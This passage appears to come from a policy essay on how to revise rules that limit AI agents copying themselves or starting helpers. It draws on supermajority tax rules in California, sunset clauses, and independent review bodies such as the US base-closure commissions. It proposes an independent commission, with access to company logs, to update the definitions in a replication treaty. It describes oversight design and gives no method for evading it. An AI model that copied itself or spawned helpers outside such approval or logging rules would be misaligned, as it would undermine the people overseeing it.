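One defence is to make a looser definition harder to adopt than a stricter one. California has a similar rule for taxes. Since voters passed Proposition 13 in 1978, the state legislature has needed a two-thirds majority in both houses to raise taxes but only a simple majority to cut them. Legislators responded by raising money through "fees", which needed only a simple majority. In 1997 the state's Supreme Court upheld one such fee on companies linked to lead pollution. In 2010 voters reclassified many fees as taxes.

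Such disputes would be worse with rules on AI copying, because one change can loosen a rule in one respect and tighten it in another. Suppose a regulator no longer requires approval for each helper an agent starts, but now requires a complete log of every copy. Developers would call the new rule stricter, while critics would call it looser. Someone other than the developers and the regulator would have to decide which majority the change needed.

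Unequal majorities also make it easy to lock in a rule adopted in a panic. If a council of 100 members can tighten a rule by simple majority but needs two-thirds to loosen it, 51 members can impose a limit after an alarming incident, and 34 can keep it even if the alarm turns out to be false. To prevent this, the limit could lapse after a year unless a majority voted to confirm it, and the two-thirds requirement could apply only after that second vote. If the limit lapsed, the earlier rule would return, so the council would never be left without one.

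### Independent revisers

How well all these tools work depends on who uses them. AI companies revise their own thresholds quickly but can weaken them whenever meeting them becomes expensive. NIH's committee on recombinant DNA was somewhat independent of the scientists whose work it advised on, though most of its early members were scientists themselves. In his foreword to the study by Molloy and colleagues, the British peer Philip Norton endorses its call for an independent reviewer who reports to the legislature before a law comes up for renewal.

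A good report doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. Britain already had an independent reviewer of control orders, Lord Carlile, who reported on them before the debate that 13 MPs attended. An independent body has more effect if its recommendation takes effect unless legislators reject it. The United States closed military bases this way in five rounds between 1988 and 2005. Every member of Congress wanted to protect the bases at home, so an independent commission drew up a list that Congress could reject only as a whole. Congress never rejected a list, but it has refused to authorise another round since 2005, because legislators tend to object to losing control of a decision.

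A similar commission could revise the definitions in a replication treaty every year, while governments kept control of the basic prohibition. Finding members would be the hardest part. Most people who understand how large groups of AI agents behave have worked for a company that runs them, and many own shares in one. The commission would need its own staff, access to the companies' logs, and enough computing power to repeat the tests itself.
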